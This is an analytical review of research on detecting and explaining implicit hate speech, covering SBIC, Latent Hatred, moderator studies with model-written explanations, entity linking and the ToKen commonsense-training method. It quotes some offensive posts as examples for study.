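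The writer of another post said that all-female casts bothered them and that they had never noticed the hundreds of films without any women. The annotators wrote that the post implied "women aren't good actors" and "women can't be in leading roles", while the model predicted no targeted group. But the post may well be mocking people who complain about such casts, in which case the model's answer was better than the annotators'.

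### Why one task needs the background knowledge and the other doesn't

A slur, a swear word or a familiar joke formula is often enough to show that a post is offensive. All three are common in SBIC because of where its posts come from, so a model can score well without understanding what a post implies.

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BiasX*, found good evidence of this. They trained a newer classifier on SBIC, reaching an F1 of 87.5, and then searched its mistakes for posts that people could still label with confidence. The toxic posts it had missed included "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!", which has no hostile words but implies that a woman couldn't have written the program. It had also wrongly flagged harmless posts, including one in which someone swore about a rainy autumn.

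Writing the implied statement is harder because the model has to choose among tens of thousands of stereotypes, and the right one depends on premises that the post leaves out. To get from the boyfriend remark to "women can't program", a reader must know that "coded it up" means writing software, that the listener has just claimed the work as her own, and that people often expect programmers to be men. SBIC includes the conclusion but not these premises.

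A model trained only on conclusions can learn a shortcut, such as writing "women are less qualified" whenever a post mentions women and hiring. That shortcut works for the hiring sentence but fails for "We should hire more women, because they keep outscoring the men", which has the same topic and the opposite implication. Sap and colleagues concluded that models would need common-sense reasoning about social implications, especially where a post and its implied statement have few words in common.

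Larger models have since become much better at this without any training on the frames. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) gives the example of someone who explains away any complaint from a woman by saying that she must be on her period. GPT-3's answer was that this is an acceptable explanation, while GPT-3.5's was that it is a stereotype that women's emotions depend solely on their menstrual cycle. One scenario can't show how often either model gets it right, but GPT-3.5's answer is the kind of sentence that SBIC was meant to teach models to write.

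Still, detection and explanation don't always improve together. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from 2024, on 2,344 implicitly misogynistic posts from SBIC and a similar corpus. With no added knowledge, it flagged 96.6% of them, but there were no harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Retrieved background text didn't help, and passages from two books on misogyny cut the figure to 72.3%. Yet when two of the researchers compared explanations without knowing which system had written them, they preferred those written with retrieved text. They agreed with each other only modestly at first, so the preference needs checking with outside judges.

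### Several right answers for each post

A post can imply more than one thing. "Women aren't good actors" is about ability, while "women can't be in leading roles" could be about ability, audiences or what the writer thinks is proper. SBIC keeps all three annotators' answers and the scoring accepts any of them, but a valid implication that no annotator thought of still scores badly.

Training pairs the same post with several different statements, so the model learns to divide its probability among them. Greedy decoding then probably favours whatever annotators write most often about the group, which would help explain the stock stereotypes.

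The annotation form may have contributed too. It asked what US society associates with the group and told people to use simple phrases, so an annotator could answer with a well-known stereotype that the post only loosely suggests. One post described a teacher scolding a Black pupil who had missed the bin with a paper ball, and the annotators' answers included "are good at basketball". That belief is part of the joke's background, but not quite what the joke conveys. In the terms used earlier, the annotators sometimes entered part of K, the background knowledge, in the field for I, the implied statement.

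### The annotators' own beliefs

Asking annotators for society's stereotypes keeps their own opinions out of the implied statement, but those opinions can still affect their answers to earlier questions. The form asked about groups only if the annotator had first marked the post as possibly offensive. Someone who thinks it obvious that women get jobs because of their sex could mark "She only got the job because she's a woman" as harmless, and would then write no implied statement. SBIC may therefore be missing some stereotypes that its annotators shared.

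Evidence suggests that beliefs affect that first answer. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later project also led by Sap, compared people's ratings of posts with their identities and political and racial attitudes. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

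SBIC's annotators were 55% women and 36 years old on average, but 82% were White and only 4% were Black. Three people annotated each post, so many posts about Black Americans probably had no Black annotator. A more varied pool would help, though averaging everyone's answers would still hide their disagreements.

### The same posts in five countries

All the annotators lived in the United States or Canada, and Sap and colleagues say that they take an American view of bias and power. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, tested how much this matters by asking people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label posts as hateful or not. They used 980 posts from SBIC and 600 from the first four countries. Five people in each country labelled each post, and their majority vote set that country's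 label.

All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, but much of the disagreement isn't due to nationality. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, while groups of five drawn at random from all the annotators agreed on about 81%. For the SBIC posts alone, two countries agreed on 80.5%. Agreement varied between pairs, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through a different website, which could account for part of that gap.

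These figures are for a yes-or-no label. Implied statements probably vary more between countries, because they depend on more local knowledge. A reader who has never heard of the EFF, a South African political party, would miss what a complaint about it implies.

Models can inherit the American view as well. On the SBIC posts, GPT-4 matched the American majority label 82.1% of the time and the Singaporean majority label 75.3% of the time. Asking it whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" didn't bring it closer to the Singaporean labels, so naming the country evidently didn't make up for a lack of knowledge about it.

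### Do written-out implications help people?

Sap and colleagues hoped that moderators and writers would use these explanations. In *BiasX*, Zhang and colleagues tested them on 454 American crowdworkers, who played the part of moderators. Each judged the same 30 SBIC posts: ten easy ones, ten that were subtly toxic, and ten that looked toxic but weren't. Participants could allow a post, mark it as aggressive but harmless, put a warning on it or block it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four conditions:

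- no explanation
- only the name of the targeted group, supplied by a model
- an explanation written by GPT-3.5, which had seen six examples
- an explanation written by the researchers, who acted as the experts

The full explanation gave the targeted group and the implied statement for a toxic post, and a note such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" for a harmless one.

On the subtly toxic posts, expert-written explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over no explanation, and GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4. The gap arose mainly because GPT-3.5 was often wrong.

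| | GPT-3.5's explanations | Experts' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic posts: correct explanations | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Subtly toxic posts: correct judgements | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless posts that looked toxic: correct explanations | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harmless posts that looked toxic: correct judgements | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy posts: correct judgements | 98.0% | 97.0% |

(The table counts only whether a participant put the post on the right side of the line between toxic and harmless. The gains of 7.2 and 2.4 points don't match it exactly, apparently because they use the four separate labels.)

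The 64.1% is surprisingly low. Only toxic posts came with a stereotype in the expert's explanation, so participants who followed the explanations would have got every post right. Yet in over a third of their judgements on the subtly toxic posts, people were shown a correct account of the implication and still treated the post as harmless. Perhaps they didn't think the post implied it, or they saw the implication and didn't mind. The experiment can't separate the two, but more liberal participants were more accurate on all three sets of posts, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about values.

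For the same reason, the gain of 7.2 points doesn't prove that people thought harder. Some may just have followed the hint. The group's name alone was also a hint, but it didn't improve accuracy. The median judgement took 10.6 seconds with no explanation and about 15 seconds in each of the other three conditions, including the one with only the group's name. More people found the task mentally demanding with only the name (56%) than with a full explanation (41%), perhaps because they had to guess why the name was there.

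Ten posts of each kind is a small sample, and a single explanation can make a large difference. When GPT-3.5 explained one subtly toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of participants judged it correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

### When the explanation is wrong

Other studies have found the same danger. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue that each of 100 tweets was hateful and also that it wasn't. The study had 2,400 people rate how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5. Tweets labeled not hateful in the original dataset averaged 3.16 with no explanation, 3.64 when GPT-3 argued that they were hateful, and 2.73 when it argued that they weren't.

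Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. This probably overstates the harm. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority judgment of three raters changed after an explanation was added, but three different people rated the tweet with the explanation, so some majority judgments would have changed anyway.

Showing both arguments together barely changed the average ratings. The version that worked best, in which GPT-3 reasoned step by step for each side, averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters didn't scroll down to read it all. Moderators with long queues are unlikely to read more of it.

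An implied statement written by a person can be just as persuasive. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, gave ChatGPT 795 tweets that an earlier project had labelled as implicitly hateful, and it failed to flag 159 of them. Crowdworkers then rated those 159 from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). The average score was −0.41 when the tweet was shown alone, −0.52 with ChatGPT's reasons for not flagging it, and +0.29 with the original annotator's implied statement.

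That last change could mean that the statement helped people notice something they had missed, or that the statement itself gave them the idea. We can't tell which from the data, because the only evidence that these tweets are hateful is the label from the same earlier project. The same doubt applies to any tool that shows moderators an implied statement, since the statement both explains the text and suggests how to read it.

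Better models make fewer mistakes, but there's little sign that people have become better at catching the remaining ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to adopt a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations from a system built on recent models, including Claude. The explanations stayed fluent even when the system flagged a harmless text, and some exaggerated how toxic a text was.

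### Professional moderators and people learning to spot bias

Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with coloured tags on the words that named the target and the abuse.

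The tags saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and 84% of the moderators liked them best. The policy rule did not affect speed. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy, even on the hateful posts where the researchers had deliberately given a wrong explanation.

This is reassuring about professionals, but it doesn't settle whether implied statements would help them. Tags attach to particular words, and no word in the boyfriend remark is abusive. A moderator would have to read a sentence explaining the implication instead, which takes longer. Professionals might also be more likely to accept a wrong explanation of a subtle post than a wrong tag on a blatant one.

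People who want to learn to notice bias for themselves may need practice more than explanations. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026) had 160 people rate everyday scenes before and after a short lesson on slights against disabled people. Some read about the subject, and the others chatted with a disabled character played by a language model. Of those who chatted, some had no coach, some had a coach suggesting respectful remarks, and some had a coach suggesting biased ones.

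The chats generally improved recognition more than reading did. The biased coach helped people most to tell slights from neutral scenes, although they often rejected its suggestions, but it also made them more negative overall. People's judgements stayed more balanced with the respectful coach or no coach. The readers saw general material, not an explanation of each scene, so the result isn't direct evidence against BiasX. It suggests that a writing assistant might teach more by asking what a draft implies before giving an answer.

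## Entity descriptions added to the Latent Hatred posts

Some of the premises SBIC leaves out are facts about named people, places and events, which a program can look up. Several researchers have tried this on Latent Hatred, a corpus of posts from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups.

### A corpus with most of the swearing removed

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) set out to collect implicit hate speech, which attacks a group through indirect or coded wording. They gathered 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017, using the three most-followed accounts in each of eight movements, such as white nationalists and anti-immigrant groups. They kept tweets containing words typical of each movement, then removed those that an existing classifier marked as offensive or that contained a listed slur or swear word. Only 3.2% of the hateful posts in the finished corpus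 contain profanity, compared with 28.5% in SBIC, so a model usually needs other clues to detect them.

Crowdworkers sorted the tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither. Three trained research assistants then divided the implicitly hateful tweets into six classes, with a small remainder.

| Class | Share | What the posts do |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 24.2% | Present the majority as the real victims of racism |
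| Incitement | 20.0% | Promote hate groups or their ideas, or show off their strength |
| Stereotypes | 17.9% | Link a group with something bad, such as crime |
| Inferiority | 13.6% | Imply that one group is worth less than another |
| Irony | 12.6% | Demean people through sarcasm or jokes |
| Threats | 10.5% | Hint at harm or at taking away rights |
| Other | 1.2% | Anything else |

The post "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" is an example of irony. Its writer pretends to be appalled in order to suggest that Disney hires only foreigners.

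Some classes were very small at first, such as irony, which had only 134 posts. ElSherief and colleagues therefore added posts from their own unused tweets and from two other collections, including SBIC. This brought irony to 797 posts and the whole corpus to 22,584, of which 6,346 are implicitly hateful. Two annotators named the target group and wrote an implied statement for each implicitly hateful post.

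The classes overlap, but each post has only one label. On two test batches, the research assistants' agreement was 0.61 and 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For irony it was only 0.40 and 0.31. Brook and Markov later found many doubtful labels. For example, one post is labeled a hateful stereotype but seems only to report that more Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin. Some of the answers counted as model errors on this corpus are therefore open to dispute.

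### Vectors from Wikidata and ConceptNet

ElSherief and colleagues were the first to try adding outside knowledge to these posts. Their main classifier used BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They searched each post for words and short phrases, such as "Islam" or "antifa", that matched an entry in Wikidata, and attached a ready-made vector for that entry to BERT's vector for the post. A small neural network then assigned the label. A second version did the same with ConceptNet.

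| | Implicit hate or not (F1) | Type of implicit hate (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.4 | 58.6 |
| BERT with Wikidata | 69.9 | 54.4 |
| BERT with ConceptNet | 69.3 | 54.3 |

Neither Wikidata nor ConceptNet helped. Most of the drop of about 4 points in the right-hand column comes from the "other" class, which contains only 80 posts, about 16 of them in the test set. Macro F1 gives every class the same weight, however small. The published figures imply that F1 for "other" fell from about 25 to about 1 with Wikidata and 2 with ConceptNet. Average F1 across the six named classes fell by only about 1 point.

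The way the researchers added the knowledge may explain why it did so little. Only 49% of posts matched anything in Wikidata, and none matched more than one entry. Nearly every post matched something in ConceptNet, but the program averaged the vectors of all the matches, blending the meanings of ordinary words, which BERT already represents. A vector for "antifa" places it near related topics but doesn't encode any particular fact about it. ElSherief and colleagues suggested that models might need to reason about how the entities in a post relate to one another.

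### Looking up Charlottesville

Lin (2022), in *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, replaced the vectors with readable sentences from Wikipedia. Her leading example is this post:

"don't worry, charlottesville was just the beginning. we're growing extremely fast"

The annotators gave the post's implied statement as "larger white supremacist events will happen". A reader needs to know about the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville to work that out.

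Lin used an entity linker called REL to find the right Wikipedia page. *REL* (van Hulst, Hasibi and colleagues, 2020) explains how the linker chooses a page, and steps 1 to 3 below come from that explanation.

1. **Find the name.** REL marks "charlottesville" as a name and gives a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that this is one.
2. **List possible pages.** It collects up to seven. Four are the pages that links with this wording most often lead to, and three are the ones that best fit the surrounding words.
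3. **Choose one.** REL weighs how often the wording leads to each page, how well the page fits the surrounding words, and how well it fits the pages chosen for other names in the text. Here it chooses the page about the city. It gives this choice a second confidence score.
4. **Discard weak links.** Lin drops a link if the first score is below 0.4 or the second is below 0.2. The link to the city survives.
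5. **Fetch a description.** The program takes the first two sentences of the page. They describe Charlottesville as an independent city in Virginia with a population of 46,597.
6. **Join the texts.** It removes very common words from the post and the description and puts the two together.
7. **Encode.** Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT designed for whole sentences, turns the joined text into one vector of 768 numbers.
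8. **Classify.** A small neural network with three hidden layers reads the vector and picks a label.

The network labelled this post a threat, but the correct class is incitement.

The link went wrong at step 3. Most people who link the word "Charlottesville" on a web page probably mean the city. The post has only ten other words of context, and one of them, "growing", suits a city. It also lacks a second name, such as a rally speaker's, that might have pointed to the right page.

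Entity linkers have a known weakness with place names that stand for something else, such as "France" for the French team. Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023), in *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, found that REL linked 27.1% of such names to the wrong page, and none of the other systems they tested did better. The rate may well be higher for tweets, because many of the test cases came from sports news and REL had been trained on similar news.

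Lin's thresholds can't catch a wrong link that REL scores highly. In van Hulst and colleagues' sample output, a basketball report mentions "Dinamo ( Russia)", and REL links the name to a Romanian football club. The link's scores are 0.99 and 0.70, so it would easily have passed Lin's thresholds.

### A gain on one task and a loss on the other

Lin tested the method by having the classifier label posts as hateful or not and sort implicitly hateful posts into the six classes. She ran each task with the post alone and again with the descriptions added.

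| | Post only | Post and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Hateful or not (macro F1)** | 65% | 75% |
| **Which of six classes (macro F1)** | 52% | 41% |
| White grievance | 62% | 52% |
| Threats | 56% | 43% |
| Stereotypes | 55% | 44% |
| Incitement | 52% | 45% |
| Inferiority | 51% | 40% |
| Irony | 33% | 20% |

Lin's table calls the first task "explicit hate speech classification", which is misleading because about 91% of the hateful posts in it were implicit. Her data contained 12,143 posts, of which 5,791 were implicitly hateful and 567 explicitly so. Together these made up 52% of the posts, so a program that called every post hateful would have been right that often. Adding entity descriptions improved performance in deciding whether a post is hateful and reduced it in deciding what kind of implicit hate a post contains. The results don't show that descriptions help with explicit hate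 and hurt with implicit hate.

Lin also compares her 75% precision with the 68% that ElSherief and colleagues got using Wikidata. The two figures aren't comparable. Hers is an average over the hateful and harmless classes on a set that is about half hateful, while theirs covers only the hateful class on a set where most posts are harmless. Their Wikidata model had slightly higher accuracy, at 77% to her 75%.

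The size of the gain is also open to doubt. When Brook and Markov repeated the linking on 21,480 posts from the corpus, REL found an entity in only 44.7% of them, so the other posts got no description. If coverage was similar in Lin's data and her classifier classified the posts without descriptions much as before, accuracy on the posts with descriptions would have had to rise by about 22 points (10 / 0.447) to produce the 10-point gain in overall accuracy.

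Two sentences from Wikipedia may not be enough to do that. When Brook and Markov reran the experiment with a newer encoder, it scored 0.70 with entity linking and 0.72 without it. Lin also didn't check whether unrelated descriptions would have worked as well, which the Tox-BART researchers later did.

### What the word "rally" can and can't do

There is a plausible reason descriptions might help with one task and hurt with the other, even if the gain is smaller than Lin reported. To see which words her classifier relied on, Lin used LIME, a method that removes words from a text and measures how the prediction changes. For a post celebrating Charlottesville, the important words included "rally", which came from the description. For a post mentioning David Duke, they included the name of the Ku Klux Klan, the white supremacist organisation he once led. Both terms are more likely to appear beside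 a hateful post than a harmless one, though neither is an insult.

Such words are a clue to the topic, and topic alone can help separate hateful posts from harmless ones. Topic is much less useful for separating six kinds of hateful post, because people can complain, joke or make threats about the same group. The encyclopedia descriptions also don't include the writer's attitude. Someone who wrote "I'm afraid Charlottesville was just the beginning" would be warning about the movement, but the program would attach the same description to that post as to the boast.

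This limitation affects irony most. A description of Disney might explain that it is an entertainment company, but to understand the Disney post, a reader has to notice that the writer isn't really horrified. Irony's F1 fell from 33% to 20%, the largest proportional drop. Incitement's fell least, perhaps because its posts often promote a group or event and the description explains what that is.

White grievance doesn't fit Lin's explanation so well. She says it was the easiest class for her model because its posts contain more words such as "rally" and "KKK". But it was already the easiest class when she gave the model only the posts, and its score fell by 10 points when she added the descriptions.

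The descriptions may also have drowned out the posts. The version of Sentence-BERT that Lin used represents a text by averaging the vectors of its words or word parts. For a post of m words and a description of k words, the result is roughly

v = (m × a + k × b) / (m + k)

where a is the average vector for the post's words and b is the average for the description's. The Charlottesville post has 11 words and the description of the city has 26, so the post contributes only about 30% of the final vector. (This is approximate, since the program first removes common words and BERT adjusts each word's vector to suit its neighbours.) A faint signal of sarcasm could easily get lost. Lin herself concluded that simply joining the texts wasn't enough and that a model needed a better way to relate the description to the post.

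### Correcting the links by hand

Lin then picked some wrong predictions at random and corrected the linking errors in them. She reports two cases in which this fixed the prediction.

When the Charlottesville post was paired with a description of the city, the classifier relied on the words "worry" and "fast" and classified the post as a threat. Lin replaced the description with one of the 2017 rally, and the prediction changed to incitement.

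The other post began "bernie bros are entitled white males". REL missed "bernie bros", a disparaging name for some supporters of the American senator Bernie Sanders. Instead, it linked "white males" to a page about white people as a racial category, and the classifier labelled the post harmless. When given a description of "bernie bros" that mentioned sexist attacks on Hillary Clinton, the classifier labelled the post hateful, as the annotators had.

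In both cases the classifier could use the right facts once it had them, so the problem was the entity linking. Two other posts show a different problem.

- **"white privilege conference this week"**, followed by a Nazi-themed hashtag. REL found the right page and the program added a definition of white privilege. The annotators had chosen incitement, because they took the post to be promoting the event. The classifier chose white grievance, apparently because "white privilege" now appeared over and over.
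- **A post about poor attendance at Atlanta Hawks games**, which reports that white Southerners felt uncomfortable among Black crowds. The description correctly explained that the Hawks are a basketball team that plays in Atlanta. The classifier answered "stereotypes" with or without it, while the official label is incitement.

Correcting the links would not help here. The reader has to work out why someone would announce the conference in the first post, and what the writer is suggesting about Black spectators in the second. The second label is also questionable, since the post reads like a news headline and "stereotypes" seems at least as good an answer as "incitement".

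Lin doesn't say how many links she corrected or how many corrections made no difference, so we can't tell from her examples which kind of failure is more common. Brook and Markov checked the linking itself in a random sample of 100 posts. REL made 79 links, 18 of them wrong, and missed another 28 names. They blame much of this on missing capital letters, which are common on social media. In one post about a report that "trump" had sought visas for foreign workers, REL linked the name to the trump card in card games, so the classifier received an explanation of how trumps outrank other suits.

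A perfect linker would remove errors of this kind, but understanding even the corrected Charlottesville post takes more than the right description. The new description identifies the name as a reference to a white supremacist rally. To reach the implied statement, a reader must also see that "just the beginning" means more events will follow, that "we" refers to the people behind the rally, and that "don't worry" is meant to reassure supporters. The classifier may have chosen "incitement" from the word "rally" alone, without making any of these inferences.

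Better encoders have since beaten Lin's score using only the text of the posts. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) reported a macro F1 of 81.7% on Latent Hatred in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*. They left out explicit hate and used a different mix of posts, so the gap between Lin's 75% and their 81.7% is only approximate. Another of their models still missed some posts that seem to need outside facts, such as one about the "alt-lite" and the "alt-right", two factions of the American far right. A correct description might help with those posts.

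### Posts that name nobody

Posts that name no entity gain nothing from entity linking. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" names no person, place or event for REL to link, so the classifier would receive the same words as before. Linking "women" to its Wikipedia page wouldn't help much either, because the page's first two sentences would define the word without mentioning the stereotype the post implies.

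An encyclopedia would help little with many of the posts that ElSherief and colleagues' model missed. They sorted 100 of these posts by what made them difficult, counting some in more than one category. Coded symbols, such as a hashtag made from the initials of a white-pride slogan, appeared in 15%, and a program could look those up if it had a suitable list. But 19% depended on how the parts of a sentence fit together, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" hints that his being white is a reason to like him. Colloquial or idiomatic phrases, such as "infrastructure is the white man's game", appeared in 17%, and 15% of the posts were ironic.

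Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* that looking up facts for a sarcastic post can add noise that hides the sarcasm. Their example is "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", which a reader understands by imagining the situation and recognising the false praise. Their system therefore sorts posts before deciding what to add. If a post contains a clue such as a person, place or event, a language model writes an explanation of it. If the meaning depends on a situation the post doesn't describe, a language model tries to infer that situation. The system adds nothing to posts whose meaning is plain.

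This works only if the sorting step is accurate, and the researchers trained that step on just five examples of each kind. The Charlottesville post, for example, is hard to sort because it contains a name to look up and also depends on who "we" refers to.

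## ToKen: training on commonsense facts before learning from few examples

A model can be trained on a large store of everyday facts before it sees any posts. This doesn't require a name to look up, so it might help with texts such as the hiring sentence. *ToKen* (AlKhamissi, Ladhak and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on a store called ATOMIC 2020, then taught it to recognise hate speech from as few as 16 posts. Its F1 was 17.83 points higher than that of a model trained on the posts alone, but most of the gain came from having the model answer some simpler questions first.

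### Facts about everyday events

ConceptNet mainly describes words and things. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) focuses on events instead. Its knowledge base, ATOMIC 2020, holds 1.33 million triples with 23 relations. About 920,000 of the triples describe people's motives, needs and reactions.

| Start | Relation | End |
|---|---|---|
| X gives Y gifts | xIntent (why X does it) | to be thoughtful |
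| X gives Y gifts | xNeed (what X must do first) | buy the presents |
| X gives Y gifts | xAttr (how X comes across) | generous |
| X adopts a cat | HinderedBy | X is allergic to cats |
| bread | ObjectUse | make french toast |

Either end of an ATOMIC triple can be a whole event, so ATOMIC can hold some of the reasoning that ConceptNet leaves out. For example, step 3 of the hiring derivation might become the invented triple (X lowers the hiring standard, xReason, too few applicants met it), where xReason gives the cause of an event. Only 334 real triples use xReason.

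A bigger problem is that X could be anyone, so such a triple can explain why an employer lowers a standard but can't connect lower standards with women. Hwang and colleagues also had crowdworkers remove prejudiced descriptions of people from some of the facts they took from ConceptNet. This makes ATOMIC a better guide to the world but leaves it with less knowledge of stereotypes.

### How COMET learns to complete a triple

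A store of facts covers only the events entered in it. COMET, the method behind the model that Mehrabi and colleagues audited, trains a language model to write the end of a triple from its start and relation. For example, the model receives "X runs out of steam", the relation xWant and a marker showing where to begin writing, and training raises the probability that it writes "to get some energy". After training, the model can write endings for events that nobody entered.

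Hwang and colleagues tested several models on events that were not in the training triples. Crowdworkers accepted 84.5% of the endings written by BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), after it was trained on the triples. They accepted 73.0% of the endings from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was given a few examples in its prompt. For the largest version of GPT-2, the acceptance rate was 36.6% without training on the triples and 72.5% with it.

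These gains don't prove that the models learned many new facts. The test events were new, so most of a model's knowledge about them must have come from its earlier training on ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the triples may mainly teach a model to express knowledge it already has. Consistent with this, when they asked GPT-2 what might hinder an event, without first training it on the triples, only 1.3% of its answers were plausible. Its earlier training text presumably described plenty of obstacles, but the model didn't treat the prompt as a request for them.

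### ToKen's training, step by step

1. **Train BART on ATOMIC.** A template turns each triple into a sentence. The model reads "After PersonX runs out of steam, PersonX would want" and learns to write "to get some energy".
2. **Train it on StereoSet (optional).** StereoSet is a collection of about 17,000 sentences that other researchers wrote to measure stereotypes in language models. The model reads a group, a type of bias and a stereotypical sentence, and learns to write the sentence's context.
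3. **Choose between 16 and 1,024 posts from SBIC.** A quarter are inoffensive, a quarter are offensive but not hate speech, and half are hate speech.
4. **Train the model on those posts.** One version learns to write only the label, hate speech or not. The other learns to answer a chain of subtasks first: whether the post is offensive, whether it targets a group, an individual or neither, and which group.
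5. **Repeat with ten different samples of posts** and average the F1 scores on SBIC's test posts.

AlKhamissi and colleagues report that training on the templates in step 1 led to much better hate speech detection than training on the raw triples, although both contain the same facts. Evidently the wording of the training text matters a great deal, separately from any effect of the facts.

A model learns less about stereotypes from StereoSet than the dataset's name suggests. In one training example, the group is "Cape Verde", the type of bias is "race", and the sentence is "They rely on the ports." The correct output is "Cape Verde has a lot of water." AlKhamissi and colleagues call this output an explanation, but it is closer to a statement about geography. The model also never has to come up with a stereotype, because the input already contains it.

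SBIC has no label for hate speech, so AlKhamissi and colleagues derived one from two of its other fields:

hate speech = offensive AND aimed at a group

The subtasks therefore spell out the label's definition. A model that answers the first two correctly needs only a simple rule to get the last one right. The subtasks also give the model more to learn from, since 16 posts provide 64 answers instead of 16.

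### Where the 17.83 points come from

| Training with 16 posts | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 45.31 | |
| Adding "offensive?" and "group or individual?" | 50.79 | +5.48 |
| Adding "which group?" | 58.89 | +8.10 |
| Adding ATOMIC | 63.14 | +4.25 |

Splitting the task accounts for 13.58 points, or about three-quarters of the gain, and training on ATOMIC's 1.33 million facts accounts for 4.25. Naming the group helped almost twice as much as training on ATOMIC.

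One post that the label-only model missed included the words "Call me sexist but I do not approve of female football presenters". The model with subtasks identified women as the target and labelled the post correctly. It could identify the target from the word "female" alone, which takes much less background knowledge than working out an implied stereotype.

The starting score of 45.31 is also suspiciously low. A program that flagged every post would beat it if more than 29% of the test posts were hate speech. A smaller version of BART, trained on the label alone, scored 53.49. In a separate comparison that used five runs, the large model scored 52.67 when trained on the label alone, and adding the subtasks raised its score by only 5.54 points.

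Part of the trouble is that training on so few posts is unstable. On the development posts, the label-only model's scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with about 2 for ToKen. An average of ten runs with that much spread has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 17.83 is very uncertain. ToKen's stability may be its most useful property for anyone with only a handful of labelled posts.

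The model's errors also give little sign that it became better at inferring what posts leave unsaid. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that as the number of training posts grew, ToKen's advantage came largely from fewer false alarms, while the share of hateful posts it missed stayed almost constant. If ATOMIC were supplying the unstated premises, that share should have fallen.

### ATOMIC and StereoSet with more posts

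The table gives F1 for each number of training posts.

| Training | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 45.31 | 53.23 | 56.41 | 60.12 | 64.37 | 70.29 | 73.95 |
| Label only, after ATOMIC | 44.76 | 49.60 | 64.89 | 69.38 | 70.09 | 72.32 | 73.97 |
| Label only, after StereoSet | 53.30 | 54.68 | 54.17 | 61.41 | 67.69 | 71.25 | 73.68 |
| Label and subtasks only | 58.89 | 61.77 | 68.03 | 70.25 | 70.28 | 70.65 | 72.76 |
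| Label and subtasks, after ATOMIC | 63.14 | 62.01 | 67.96 | 70.94 | 70.16 | 72.29 | 72.96 |
| Label and subtasks, after StereoSet | 42.86 | 66.17 | 69.01 | 70.06 | 70.14 | 72.14 | 72.64 |
| Label and subtasks, after both | 59.74 | 63.28 | 70.08 | 70.99 | 70.57 | 72.36 | 73.80 |

Without the subtasks, ATOMIC made almost no difference at 16 posts, lowered the score by 3.6 points at 32, and raised it by 8.5 points at 64 and 9.3 at 128. With the subtasks, it added 4.25 points at 16 posts but never more than 1.6 from 32 posts upwards.

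ATOMIC produced its largest gains when the subtasks were absent. This counts against AlKhamissi and colleagues' suggestion that ATOMIC helps the model understand how the subtasks relate to one another, since it should then help most when they are present. A likelier explanation is that ATOMIC and the subtasks partly overlap in what they teach. Both give BART practice at writing short answers, so after training on one, it gains little from the other. Training on triples with shuffled endings would have tested this by keeping the practice but removing the facts, but AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report such a test.

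StereoSet's results are even less regular. At 16 posts, it raised the label-only score by 8 points and lowered the subtask score by 16, to 42.86. At 32 posts, StereoSet with subtasks gave the best result in the column. StereoSet always supplies a target group, so perhaps training on it led the model to name one for every post, and 16 examples weren't enough to correct this. But a few failed runs could also explain the drop. If three of the ten runs had scored 0 and the rest about 61, the average would be almost exactly 42.86.

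The advantage is gone by 1,024 posts, where training on labels alone scored 73.95, slightly above every version with subtasks. Even 1,024 posts is only about 2% of SBIC, so the method is mainly of interest where labelled posts are very scarce. AlKhamissi and colleagues propose trying it on languages with little labelled data, but they tested it only in English.

### Three other datasets

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the SBIC-trained models, without further training, on three other collections: HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab), HS18 (sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront) and Ethos (comments from YouTube and Reddit). The ToKen models scored higher than the label-only model on all three, but the difference was statistically significant only on HS18 and Ethos.

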